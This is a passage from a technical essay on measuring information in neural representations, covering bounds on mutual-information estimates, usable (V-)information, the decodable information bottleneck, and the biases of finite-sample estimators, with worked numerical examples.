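Poole and colleagues found that with the best critic, NWJ is correct on average but varies widely from batch to batch when the mutual information is large, while InfoNCE is stable but too low. They built a family of bounds between the two, with a setting α that raises InfoNCE's ceiling to log₂(K/α). For a batch of 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 6 bits to 12.6, but the variance also increases. None of their estimators had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

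McAllester and Stratos proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose that a method takes N samples and gives a valid lower bound on mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, its answer is, with at least 96% probability, no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

A million samples can therefore certify about 47 bits at most.

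The proof relies on the fact that if N draws from a collection are all different, the collection may be practically infinite or may have only some multiple of N² members, because repeats would be unlikely in either case. A lower bound on entropy that must hold for both collections cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller one, which is about 2 log₂ N bits plus a constant. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so a lower bound on it has the same limit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Sherjil Ozair and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for KL divergence with a limit of log₂ N, so each additional bit requires twice as many samples.

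An estimate of mutual information can still be accurate, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several methods on artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, using 128 samples at each training step. InfoNCE gave 7 bits and NWJ gave 73, while their own estimator, the difference between two cross-entropies, gave 150. However, they tuned every method using the true mutual information, which nobody knows for real data.

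Probes rarely come near this limit because their labels carry so little information. With 16 part-of-speech tags, I(Y;R) is at most 4 bits, while the theorem allows a lower bound of up to 24.6 bits even for the 412 words in Pimentel and colleagues' Marathi test set. The proof also needs a variable that could have far more than N² values, and a part-of-speech tag has only 16. The limit could matter for a probe that had to reconstruct whole sentences. McAllester and Stratos estimate that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55 bits, and a guaranteed lower bound that high would take at least 14 million sentence pairs.

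## V-information: what a limited predictor can use

Mutual information measures what an observer without limits could learn from a representation, so any weakness in the probe counts as error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, included the predictor's limits in the definition. They choose a set of predictors in advance and measure how much the representation improves the best prediction possible with that set. They call this improvement predictive V-information, or usable information.

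### The definition

A predictive family V is the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor f takes a vector r and returns f[r], a probability distribution over the values of Y. It must also return a distribution, f[∅], when it receives no input. In a linear probe, for example, f[r] is softmax(Wr + b) and f[∅] can be softmax(b).

The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can achieve without the input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest they can achieve with it:

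H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](y)]

Each infimum runs over all f in V. An infimum is like a minimum, except that the predictors may only approach it without ever reaching it. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

In the noun-and-verb example, where R has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the label, suppose that V contains every predictor that never assigns a label a probability above 0.8. Without R, the best choice is 0.5 for each label, which gives an expected log loss of 1 bit. With R, the best choice is 0.8 for the likelier label, which reduces the expected loss to 0.522 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.478 bits. This underestimates the mutual information, but it is exactly how much information the predictors in V can use.

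### Why a predictor must be able to ignore its input

Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can return a distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that returns P for every input and when there is no input.

Without this condition, an irrelevant input could appear to remove information. Suppose that 90% of words are nouns and R is a random +1 or −1, independent of the label. Predicting from the frequencies alone gives an average loss of 0.469 bits per word. A linear probe without the offset b that gives "noun" a probability of p when R is +1 must give it 1 − p when R is −1. Its lowest average loss is 1 bit per word, at p = 0.5. If f[∅] could be chosen freely, the V-information for this probe would be 0.469 − 1 = −0.531 bits.

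An ordinary linear probe satisfies optional ignorance because it can set W to zero and choose b freely. An MLP can do the same in its last layer.

### Three properties

V-information is never negative. For any predictor f in V, optional ignorance ensures that V also contains a predictor that returns f[∅], the distribution f gives without input, for every r. The observer can therefore do at least as well with R as without it.

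If R and Y are independent, V-information is zero. For any predictor f in V and any value r, the distribution f[r] is also available as a constant prediction. Since r has no bearing on Y, the average loss of f[r] is at least H_V(Y). Averaging over r gives H_V(Y|R) ≥ H_V(Y), and because V-information is non-negative, the two are equal. The converse is false, because V-information can be zero even when R determines Y.

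Enlarging V can lower the V-entropies H_V(Y) and H_V(Y|R) but never raise them, since the infimum runs over more predictors. V-information is the difference between the two, so it can rise or fall as V grows.

For example, suppose that 90% of words are nouns and R reveals the label. Let V contain only overconfident predictors, which always give one of the two labels a probability of 0.99. Without R, the best of them always gives "noun" the higher probability, and its average loss is 0.677 bits. With R, the loss is 0.014 bits, so the V-information is 0.663 bits. If V instead contains every possible predictor, the loss is 0.469 bits without R and zero with R, so the V-information is 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of the label. The smaller family has more V-information than this because its overconfidence adds to the loss without R, and R removes almost all of that loss.

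This cannot happen with a normal classification probe. As Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, prove, H_V(Y) equals the ordinary entropy H(Y) if V contains every constant prediction. A larger family with this property can then only have the same V-information or more, and

0 ≤ I_V(R→Y) ≤ I(Y;R) ≤ H(Y)

V-information then equals the mutual information minus the smallest average KL divergence that a probe in V can achieve. This is the best lower bound on mutual information that probes in V can give. Pimentel and colleagues' figure of 3.38 bits for English parts of speech can therefore also be used as an estimate of V-information for the MLPs they used. Dubois and colleagues regard V-information as "the correct criterion rather than an estimate" of mutual information.

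### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If V contains every possible predictor, the best one uses the true probabilities p(y|r), its KL divergence is zero, and V-information equals mutual information.

The other special case concerns numerical properties, such as a word's depth in a parse tree. Let each predictor return a Gaussian distribution for Y with a variance of ½ and a mean of w·r + c. The observer may choose w and c but not the variance. With natural logarithms, the loss on one example is

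(y − w·r − c)² + ½ ln π

Without R, the best prediction is the mean of Y, and the average loss is Var(Y) plus the constant. With R, it is the mean squared error of the best linear regression, MSE, plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

I_V(R→Y) = Var(Y) − MSE = Var(Y) · R²

Here R² is the share of variance that the regression explains and is unrelated to the symbol R for a representation. If Y has a variance of 4 and the regression explains half of it, the V-information is 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

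This version of V-information depends on the units of Y because the variance of the predictions is fixed. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both its variance and the V-information by 10,000, but leaves mutual information unchanged. A figure in bits from such a family therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of Y.

Other families give other familiar measures of spread. The V-entropy of a number is its average distance from the median, plus a constant, if the predicted density falls off exponentially with distance. (Xu and colleagues' proof uses the mean, which does not generally minimize this distance.)

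### The exclusive-or example

As in the earlier example, an invertible recoding of two random bits can hide a label from linear classifiers. V-information measures this difference in what the classifiers can use. Let A and B′ be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. (The prime distinguishes B′ from the baseline B.) The pair (A, B′) has 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

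Let V be the family of logistic probes, which are linear probes with two labels. A logistic probe computes a score

s = w₁a + w₂b′ + c

and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its loss in nats is ℓ(s) = ln(1 + eˢ) if Y is 0, and ℓ(−s) if Y is 1. Writing s₀₁ for the score when a = 0 and b′ = 1, and so on, the average loss over the four equally likely cases is

¼ [ ℓ(s₀₀) + ℓ(s₁₁) + ℓ(−s₀₁) + ℓ(−s₁₀) ]

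The function ℓ curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average of its arguments. The arguments average to zero because s₀₀ + s₁₁ and s₀₁ + s₁₀ both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The loss is therefore at least ℓ(0) = ln 2 nats, which is 1 bit. The probe can achieve a loss of 1 bit by ignoring the input, so the V-information is exactly 0 bits.

Recoding (A, B′) as (Y, B′) leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, but a logistic probe can now put a weight w on the first bit and set its offset to −w/2. With w = 2, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.73, and its loss is 0.452 bits. With w = 10, the probability is 0.993 and the loss is 0.010 bits. As w grows, the loss approaches zero and the V-information approaches 1 bit.

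| Representation | Mutual information with Y | Logistic V-information |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B′) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (Y, B′) | 1 bit | 1 bit, in the limit |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with Y but low usable information about it.

A linear rule can label three of the four cases correctly, even though the V-information is 0 bits. A logistic probe with scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3 does so, but its confident mistake on the fourth case raises its average loss to 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. A slightly different family could use the same rule to make better predictions. Each predictor in this family divides the input space with a straight line and can assign any probability to each side. It can separate the case where both bits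 are 0, where Y is certainly 0, from the other three, where Y is 1 two times out of three. The remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, so the V-information is 0.311 bits. A full description of V must therefore specify which probabilities the predictors can assign, as well as that they are linear.

### How computation creates V-information

Computing the exclusive-or raised the V-information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues argue that the purpose of representation learning is to produce this kind of increase, since learned features make labels easier to predict than raw pixels do.

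Processing can create V-information only if it does something that V cannot do for itself. Let t be a function, and let f be a predictor that uses t(R). Then f[t(r)] is a prediction from r. If V contains this combined predictor for every f in V, the observer gains nothing from receiving t(R) instead of R, and

I_V(t(R)→Y) ≤ I_V(R→Y)

A linear transformation t, such as rotating a vector, rescaling it or dropping some of its coordinates, can never increase the vector's V-information for a linear probe. A network layer can increase it because the layer also contains nonlinear steps.

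The statement "layer 8 has more information about syntax than layer 2" can therefore be true of whole layers if "information" means V-information and V is, for example, the family of linear probes. It may be false for a larger V whose probes can themselves perform the computation between the two layers.

Xu and colleagues' main example is an intercepted message encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. Let Y be some fact about the sender's plans. Encryption leaves the message's mutual information with Y unchanged, since an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one. But if V contains only programs for analysing ordinary language, the encrypted message has almost no V-information about Y, and decrypting it creates a lot. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) repeats the example to introduce usable information.

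The example depends on keeping decryption out of V. Suppose every message uses the same key and V contains all programs that finish within a second. One of those programs has the private key written into it, and the infimum includes it even if nobody could find it. The encrypted text would then have nearly as much V-information as the plain text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the general criticism that V can limit the time a predictor takes to run, but not the time needed to find it. The best predictor in V may therefore be far better than any that a researcher could train.

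### Why V-information has a direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so R provides as many bits about Y as Y does about R. V-information is not symmetric, as the exclusive-or example shows. A logistic probe gets 0 bits about Y from (A, B′). In the other direction, a linear softmax classifier uses Y to predict which of the four pairs occurred. If Y is 0, it can divide nearly all the probability between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and if Y is 1, between the other two pairs. This reduces uncertainty about the pair from 2 bits to 1, so the V-information is 1 bit in the limit. The two directions use different predictor families, because one predicts a bit and the other predicts a pair.

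Cryptography relies on a much larger asymmetry. A one-way function h is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes, for instance, takes far less time than recovering them from their product. If V contains every predictor that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, then Xu and colleagues conclude that

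I_V(X→h(X)) ≫ I_V(h(X)→X)

This claim has to be about inputs of increasing length, because for any fixed length, V could contain a look-up table that inverts h.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper does not explicitly prove the asymmetry. They prove a version for their own measure, time-bounded entropy, assuming that one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that rearrange the set of bit strings of a given length). For an observer limited to polynomial time, predicting the output and then the input takes more bits than the reverse order, and the gap grows faster than log n for strings of n bits. Under Shannon entropy, both orders take the same number of bits.

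Transformers were also trained on rule 30, a simple rule that updates each cell in a row from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight updates are believed to be hard to reverse. The models predicted the final row from the first as well as any observer could, but their predictions of the first row from the final row remained measurably worse than the theoretical limit.

### Does this violate the data-processing inequality?

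In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues describe computation as creating V-information "in violation of the data processing inequality", and in the conclusion they write that V-information invalidates the inequality.

The theory of V-information does not contradict the inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information. In the exclusive-or example, the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the recoding, as the theorem requires. V-information does not obey the same inequality, so processing data can help a limited predictor predict Y, although the theorem is often interpreted to mean that processing cannot help anyone.

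Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that for two classes, no processing can reduce the error of an optimal classifier, which knows the true probabilities. They then study a classifier that has to learn from examples. The data form two round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and the classifier estimates the centre of each cloud and assigns each point to the nearer one. For any finite, balanced training set, projecting the data onto fewer dimensions lowers their approximation of this classifier's error rate, provided the projection keeps the direction that separates the clouds.

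Suppose each centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint and there are 10 training examples per class. With 1,000 dimensions, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Projecting onto 100 dimensions reduces it to about 10%. The optimal classifier has an error rate of 2.3%.

V-information for a linear probe would not reflect this improvement. The projection is linear and keeps everything relevant to the class, so the best linear probe does equally well before and after it. The gain comes entirely from having too few examples, which is a separate reason from limited computation that processing can help. V-information leaves out this effect because its definition assumes the observer already has the best predictor in V.

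The blogger lydianottingham accepts the facts but argues that "information sneaks into the equation" through the choice of processing function. A person trying every decryption key needs to know the language to recognize the right message, and a network's weights are learned from far more data than the sentence it is processing.

Whether this objection applies depends on what the observer already has. The exclusive-or example is also a cipher, in which A is the message Y encrypted with the key B′. A alone has no mutual information with Y, so an observer who sees only A gains 1 bit of Shannon information about Y by learning the key. An observer who sees both A and B′ already has that bit, and computing the exclusive-or only makes it usable. RSA resembles the second case, because the public key determines the private one.

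The objection is stronger for trained networks. BERT's layers carry out a fixed computation, but BERT learned that computation from a large amount of text. An increase in V-information from one layer to the next may therefore reflect information about language stored in the weights, not just computational effort. This is useful for probing, since researchers usually want to find out what the network learned in training.

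### Earlier ideas

Cryptographers had long studied the information available to observers with limited computing power. Yao (1982) proposed a new information theory based on "information that can be accessed through a feasible computation", and applied it to cryptography and to pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short random seed.

Finzi and colleagues describe two versions of computational entropy that grew out of this work. One, named after Yao, depends on how far an efficient program can compress the data and still recover it. Under the other, HILL pseudoentropy, a source counts as highly random if no efficient test can distinguish it from one that is. If a generator stretches a k-bit seed into n bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k bits, because the seed determines the output. But if the generator is secure, its output looks like nearly n bits of randomness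 to an observer limited to polynomial time. Computation can therefore create apparent randomness as well as usable information.

The statisticians Morris DeGroot, in 1962, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, in 2004, had also generalized entropy by associating a form of it with each way of scoring predictions. Xu and colleagues keep the logarithmic score and restrict the predictors to a set V. This set can be as small as the set of linear probes, so researchers can estimate V-information by training an ordinary model, with guarantees on the error if V is simple enough.

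### The decodable information bottleneck

Dubois and colleagues turned V-information into an objective for training an encoder. They started from the information bottleneck, a method associated with Naftali Tishby, which looks for a representation that keeps information about the label and discards everything else about the input. It minimizes

−I(Y;R) + β I(X;R)

where β sets the balance between the two aims. Like the InfoMin principle, this objective treats a scrambled representation as just as good as a usable one.

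The decodable information bottleneck replaces the first term with −I_V(R→Y). Dubois and colleagues call a representation V-sufficient if it maximizes I_V(R→Y), so that some classifier in V can achieve the lowest possible loss.

The second term is harder to replace, because a classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog" cannot output a whole image. Dubois and colleagues instead take images with the same label, such as all the cats, and give them arbitrary new labels. They then measure how much V-information the representation has about those labels, averaged over all possible labellings, and call a V-sufficient representation V-minimal if this average is as low as possible. Written as Dec(X), for arbitrary decompositions of the input, the new objective is

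−I_V(R→Y) + β I_V(R→Dec(X))

The arbitrary labels are similar to those in Hewitt and Liang's control task, but Dubois and colleagues use them to train the encoder, so that its representations contain no information that classifiers in V could use to memorize.

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* proves that if the input determines the label and the representation is both V-sufficient and V-minimal, then every classifier in V that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the lowest possible loss on new data. To see why, suppose a classifier in V labels all the training cats correctly but gets some other cats wrong. Its outputs then differ between the two groups, so a classifier in V could use the representation to help predict an arbitrary label that marks the training cats, which V-minimality rules out.

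The theorem describes an ideal that is hard to reach. An encoder with no limits can satisfy both conditions by computing the label and outputting nothing else. The encoder then does the classification itself, so learning it from a finite dataset is as hard as learning the original classifier.

In practice, Dubois and colleagues attached several small classifiers to the encoder. One learned the real labels, and the others, typically three or four, learned arbitrary ones. Training adjusted the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the rest. To test the encoder, the researchers froze it and searched for the classifier that fitted the training images but did worst on the test images. The table gives the test loss for this worst case and for the average case, where lower is better.

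| Training of the encoder | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable information bottleneck | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Weight decay and dropout are standard ways to reduce overfitting, and the variational method approximates the original information bottleneck. The decodable version did best here, but the test closely matches the theory's assumptions. In a more ordinary classification setting, it did slightly worse than dropout.

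A separate experiment tested V-sufficiency by training encoders for MLPs of one width and then using them with classifiers of the same or a different width. Results were best when the widths matched and worst when the encoder had been trained for a wider MLP than the classifier. This fits Tschannen and colleagues' finding that a simple critic led to better representations for a linear probe than a flexible critic did.

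Dubois and colleagues also measured V-information about arbitrary labels in 562 convolutional networks trained in the usual way. Networks with more of this information tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The best of four existing measures reached 0.39 in the same experiments. Using a family V larger than the network's own remaining layers raised the correlation slightly, to 0.48, so the evidence supports the link with generalization more clearly than the claim that V must match the classifier exactly.

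## Estimating V-information from finite data

V-information is the difference between the lowest average losses that predictors in V can achieve without R and with it. A researcher doesn't know the true distribution that defines those averages or which predictors are best. They have only labelled examples and a training algorithm that returns some predictor in V.

### The recipe

The usual estimate takes four steps:

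1. Choose V, for example all linear softmax probes on 768-dimensional vectors.
2. On training data, fit a predictor f₁ that receives R and a predictor f₀ that receives no input.
3. Calculate the average log loss of each predictor on held-out examples from the same distribution.
4. Subtract the loss of f₁ from the loss of f₀.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that estimating V-information requires training only two models. For a classification probe, f₀ hardly needs training, because without an input it can at best learn how often each label occurs. The calculation is then almost the same as the one for the lower bound on mutual information.

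Let e₁ and e₀ be the amounts by which the expected losses of f₁ and f₀ exceed the lowest possible in V. Averaged over test sets,

estimate = I_V(R→Y) + e₀ − e₁

Neither excess can be negative. With 16 tags and many examples, e₀ is tiny, but f₁ may have thousands of weights to learn, so its excess is usually larger and the estimate tends to be too low.

### What can go wrong

The training algorithm may miss the best member of V. The loss of a linear softmax probe is convex, so it has no false minima and gradient descent can get as close as we like to the best fit on the training data. An MLP's loss has no such guarantee, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that training a neural network does not necessarily find the best predictor. A low MLP score may therefore reflect bad training settings. V-information itself does not depend on how well the predictor in use performs. *What Bayesian Updating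 Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, although one never makes a classification error and the other is wrong half the time.

Overfitting also adds to e₁, because the probe learns some chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in the test set.

A probe is poorly calibrated when its probabilities don't match how often it is right. This often comes from overfitting and is easier to repair. In the noun-and-verb example, the probe that gives the likelier label a probability of 0.99 yields an estimate of 0.323 bits. Dividing its scores by about 2.1 lowers that probability to 0.9 and raises the estimate to the correct 0.531 bits. A linear probe with rescaled scores is still a linear probe, so this correction does not change V. The researcher should choose the divisor on validation data.

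A shifted test set is more misleading because it can raise the estimate. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common in the training data but 90% of the test words are nouns, and R still takes its usual value for 90% of nouns and 90% of verbs. The predictor f₀ still gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit per word, while f₁ still has a loss of 0.469 bits. The estimate is therefore 0.531 bits, which is correct for the training distribution. But the test labels have an entropy of only 0.469 bits, and the true V-information on the test distribution is 0.211 bits.

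### Why the estimate can be negative

True V-information is never negative, because V contains predictors that ignore R. Training does not always find them.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each word is labeled a noun, and R is a random +1 or −1, unrelated to the label. In a training set of 20 words, R is +1 for ten words, six of them labeled nouns, and −1 for the other ten, four of them labeled nouns. The best fit gives "noun" a probability of 0.6 when R is +1 and 0.4 when it is −1. This pattern does not hold for new words, on which the probe has an average loss of 1.029 bits per word. A predictor without input has a loss of 1 bit per word, so the estimated V-information is −0.029 bits.

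The shortfall grows with the number of weights. For a probe fitted by maximum likelihood to vectors unrelated to the label, a standard approximation is (K − 1)d/(2N) nats, where K is the number of labels, d the number of dimensions and N the number of training examples. With 16 tags and 768 dimensions, the shortfall is about 0.04 bits for 200,000 words and roughly 0.4 bits for 20,000.

A clearly negative estimate therefore means that ignoring R would have been better. V includes a probe that does this, f₀, so the researcher can add it to the candidates when choosing a probe on validation data. Weight decay has a similar effect because it pulls the weights towards zero, and so towards a probe that ignores its input. Replacing every negative estimate with zero is less sound. If R is useless, the estimates scatter around or below zero, and raising only the negative ones to zero makes the average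 positive.

For an ordinary classification probe, the true V-information is a lower bound on mutual information, but noise in the test set can push a finite-sample estimate above the mutual information. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) describes V-information as neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information, which for such a probe is correct only of the estimate.

### Xu and colleagues' error bound

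Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slightly different estimate, which they call empirical V-information. It has no held-out set. The same N examples serve to find the best predictors and to measure their losses:

Î_V(R→Y) = min over V of the average of −ln f[∅](yᵢ), minus the min over V of the average of −ln f[rᵢ](yᵢ)

(The formal definition uses infima.) Suppose that every log-probability from every predictor in V lies between −F and F nats. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

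|I_V(R→Y) − Î_V(R→Y)| ≤ 4ℜ_N + 2F √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

Here ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how well V can fit noise. Each of the N examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. To score a predictor, we multiply the log-probability it gives each correct label by that example's sign, average the results and take the absolute value. Because the signs are random, a high score shows only that V is flexible. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score of any predictor in V, averaged over many samples and sign assignments.

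The Rademacher complexity ℜ_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for simple families, but it may not shrink at all for a family that can memorize. Suppose that, for any assignment of random signs to the training examples, V can give the correct label a log-probability of 0 where the sign is positive and −5 where it is negative. Then ℜ_N is at least 2.5 nats for any N, and the first term of the bound is at least 10 nats, while the V-information about 16 tags cannot exceed 2.8 nats.

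Xu and colleagues prove the bound by considering the predictor in V whose average loss on the sample is furthest from its expected loss. Changing one example changes this largest gap by at most 2F/N, so the gap is rarely far from its average. To limit the average, they compare the sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Randomly swapping examples between the two doesn't change the distribution, and these swaps produce the random signs. They apply the argument once to the loss with R and once to the loss without it, so each term is doubled and the bound can fail with probability 2δ.

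The second term does not depend on the complexity of V, so we can calculate it directly. With F = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, it is

2 × 5 × √( 2 ln 20 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.24 nats, or 0.35 bits

and the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. With a million examples, the term falls to about 0.024 nats, or 0.035 bits. Getting it down to 0.01 bits would take about 12.5 million.

Setting F to 5 also restricts the probe's predictions. Every tag must get a probability of at least e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, so with 16 tags the probe can give the correct tag a probability of at most about 0.90. Its loss can never be below 0.15 bits, which is large compared with the cross-entropy of 0.23 for Pimentel and colleagues' English probe. Setting F to 10 almost removes this minimum loss but doubles the second term.

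For linear regression with limited weights, Xu and colleagues also put a number on the complexity. If the inputs have length at most k_x and the targets at most k_y, they bound it by M/(2√N), where M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π. Substituting this into the theorem gives a total margin of

(M / 2√N) × ( 4 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)) )

(Their corollary has a 1 in place of the first 4, which seems to be a mistake.) When the vectors have length 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.40 nats. The margin grows roughly with the square of the vectors' length, so it would be useless for the long vectors inside many networks unless they were rescaled.

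### Small differences between layers

Suppose that layer 8 scores 0.03 bits higher than layer 2 in an experiment with 10,000 examples. The entropy without input cancels when we subtract the two scores, but each layer's loss with R has its own margin of error. The second part of the bound on the difference is therefore again 0.35 bits, more than ten times the observed difference, before we add the complexity of V. With a million examples, this part would shrink to about the size of the observed difference.

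The difference can still be meaningful, because the bound covers the worst distribution and the worst predictor in V, and typical errors are much smaller. The log-probability of a label is also at most zero, so its range is F rather than 2F, which halves the second term.

A paired comparison is more informative. For each test word, the researcher subtracts one probe's loss from the other's, then measures how much these differences vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5 bits, the standard error of the mean difference over 10,000 independent words is 0.005 bits, so a mean difference of 0.03 bits is six standard errors from zero. Neighbouring words are not independent, so resampling whole sentences is a safer way to estimate the standard error.

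Such a test treats the two probes as fixed, so it can show that one fitted probe predicts better than the other. Whether layer 8 has more V-information also depends on each probe's shortfall, e₁. These shortfalls may largely cancel when the layers have the same width and the probes have the same training data. But each could be about 0.04 bits with 200,000 words, so I would not read much into a difference of 0.03 bits from a single training run. Training the probes again on different samples and on increasing amounts of data would show whether the difference persists.

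### What Xu and colleagues did with the estimates

Xu and colleagues first tested their estimates on structure learning, the task of inferring from data which variables depend directly on each other. The Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968 estimates the mutual information between every pair of variables and connects them in the tree with the highest total. Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with V-information. Because V-information from X to Y can differ from V-information from Y to X, their version looks for the directed tree with the highest total.

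The experiments used data from known trees with 7 or 20 variables, each of them 10-dimensional. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 5,000, and all experiments were repeated 10 times. The measure of error was the number of wrong connections. V-information gave much more accurate trees at all sample sizes than the estimators of mutual information, which included InfoNCE and NWJ. InfoNCE was the best of these other estimators. In one simulation, a Gaussian family recovered the correct 20-variable tree from about 100 samples. The variables in that simulation were rotated copies of a central one plus Gaussian noise, which suits a Gaussian family, but the family also did well in simulations with other kinds of noise.

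A tree of 20 variables requires 380 directed estimates. For all of them to satisfy the error bound at once with 90% probability, δ must be about 0.00013, which makes the bound's second term only 1.7 times as large as with δ = 0.05. The resulting guarantee concerns the tree's total V-information, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a tree with a higher total is not necessarily more accurate.

The second experiment used simulated gene activity from the DREAM5 challenge, with 20 genes and 660 data points, to predict which genes regulate which. The models in V predicted one gene's activity from another's with a cubic polynomial and Gaussian noise of fixed variance. V-information beat four standard estimators of mutual information at every amount of data tested, though only on this one small dataset. Part of this advantage comes from V-information being directional, whereas mutual information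 gives "A regulates B" and "B regulates A" the same score.

Xu and colleagues also tried to reorder shuffled video frames, using 10,000 sequences of 20 frames showing two moving digits. Their V was a neural network that generates images. When the digits moved with some randomness, V-information fell as frames got further apart, and the tree recovered the order perfectly. When the movement was deterministic, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so the original Chow–Liu algorithm could not recover the order. V-information still recovered it for frames fewer than nine steps apart. Beyond that, the estimates became irregular, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

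The experiment on fair representations matters most for probing. A fair representation is meant to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from whoever uses it. A common method trains the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict the attribute, which amounts to minimizing V-information for the adversary's family. Xu and colleagues tested three families on datasets about income, credit and health: a weighted vote among nearby training examples, a two-layer MLP and a three-layer MLP. They trained representations against each family and then attacked each representation with all three families.

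Each family usually extracted the least information from the representations trained against it. In one case, the encoder had learned to hide the attribute from the weighted vote, yet a two-layer MLP predicted it with an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) An estimate near zero is therefore evidence only about the family used to compute it.

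### Upward bias and how to correct it

Empirical V-information has the opposite bias from the held-out estimate. In the example with 20 words and a useless R, the fitted probe has a loss of 0.971 bits per word on its own training data, so the empirical estimate is +0.029 bits, whereas the held-out estimate was −0.029. The empirical estimate can never be negative, because the minimum is taken over all of V, including predictors that ignore R, so any error is an overestimate when the true value is zero.

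Estimates of mutual information from finite data can also be biased. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) explains that mutual information is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, so even unbiased estimates of the probabilities give a biased estimate of it, and that this bias is typically a more serious problem than variance.

Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, show that empirical V-information is biased upwards even for simple families such as shallow neural networks. They study continuous inputs with discrete labels, which is also the usual setting for probes. Their correction, VI-Growth, subtracts the estimate for independent pairs:

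VI-Growth = Î_V(R→Y) − Î_V(R′→Y′)

R′ and Y′ have the same individual distributions as R and Y but are independent of each other. Shuffling the labels among the examples is one way to produce such pairs. Their true V-information is zero, so any V-information estimated from them is due to overfitting. Hewitt and Liang's control task is similar, but it gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can do well on new sentences by recognizing the word. Shuffling every label separately prevents this.

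The correction can subtract too much. Suppose R determines a fair-coin label and V can memorize any labelling of the training set. The estimate is then 1 bit for both the real and the independent pairs, so VI-Growth is zero even though the true V-information is 1 bit. The estimate for the real pairs had no upward bias to remove, because it cannot exceed 1 bit. More generally, a probe that finds a real pattern has less noise left to fit than a probe trained on shuffled labels, and the difference matters most for complex families.

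Ghosh and Motani therefore calculate VI-Growth for a sequence of increasingly complex families that ends with V, and take the maximum. They call the result ordered VI-Growth, or O-VIG. The made-up figures below illustrate this for a label with 1 bit of entropy.

| Family | Estimate on real pairs (bits) | Estimate on independent pairs (bits) | VI-Growth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
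| Small MLP | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Large MLP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If V is the family of large MLPs, its own VI-Growth is nearly useless, but O-VIG is 0.80 bits. That figure comes from the small MLPs, and it is valid for the large ones because, for classification probes, a larger family never has less V-information.

Ghosh and Motani prove that O-VIG converges better than the empirical estimate, and report that it outperformed leading methods at estimating mutual information and the complexity of datasets. They also describe it as a tighter lower bound on V-information than the empirical estimate. This comparison is odd, because an estimate with an upward bias is not a dependable lower bound. Taking a maximum also adds a small upward bias, because it favours whichever family scores well by chance on the sample.

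A researcher with plenty of labelled words can avoid most of this by using held-out data, though the resulting estimate is too low on average. The correction is more useful when there are too few examples to set any aside. If training comes close to the best fit, the empirical estimate is too high on average, so the two uncorrected estimates give a rough range for the true value, and this range narrows as the data grow.

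## Conditional probing: information beyond a baseline

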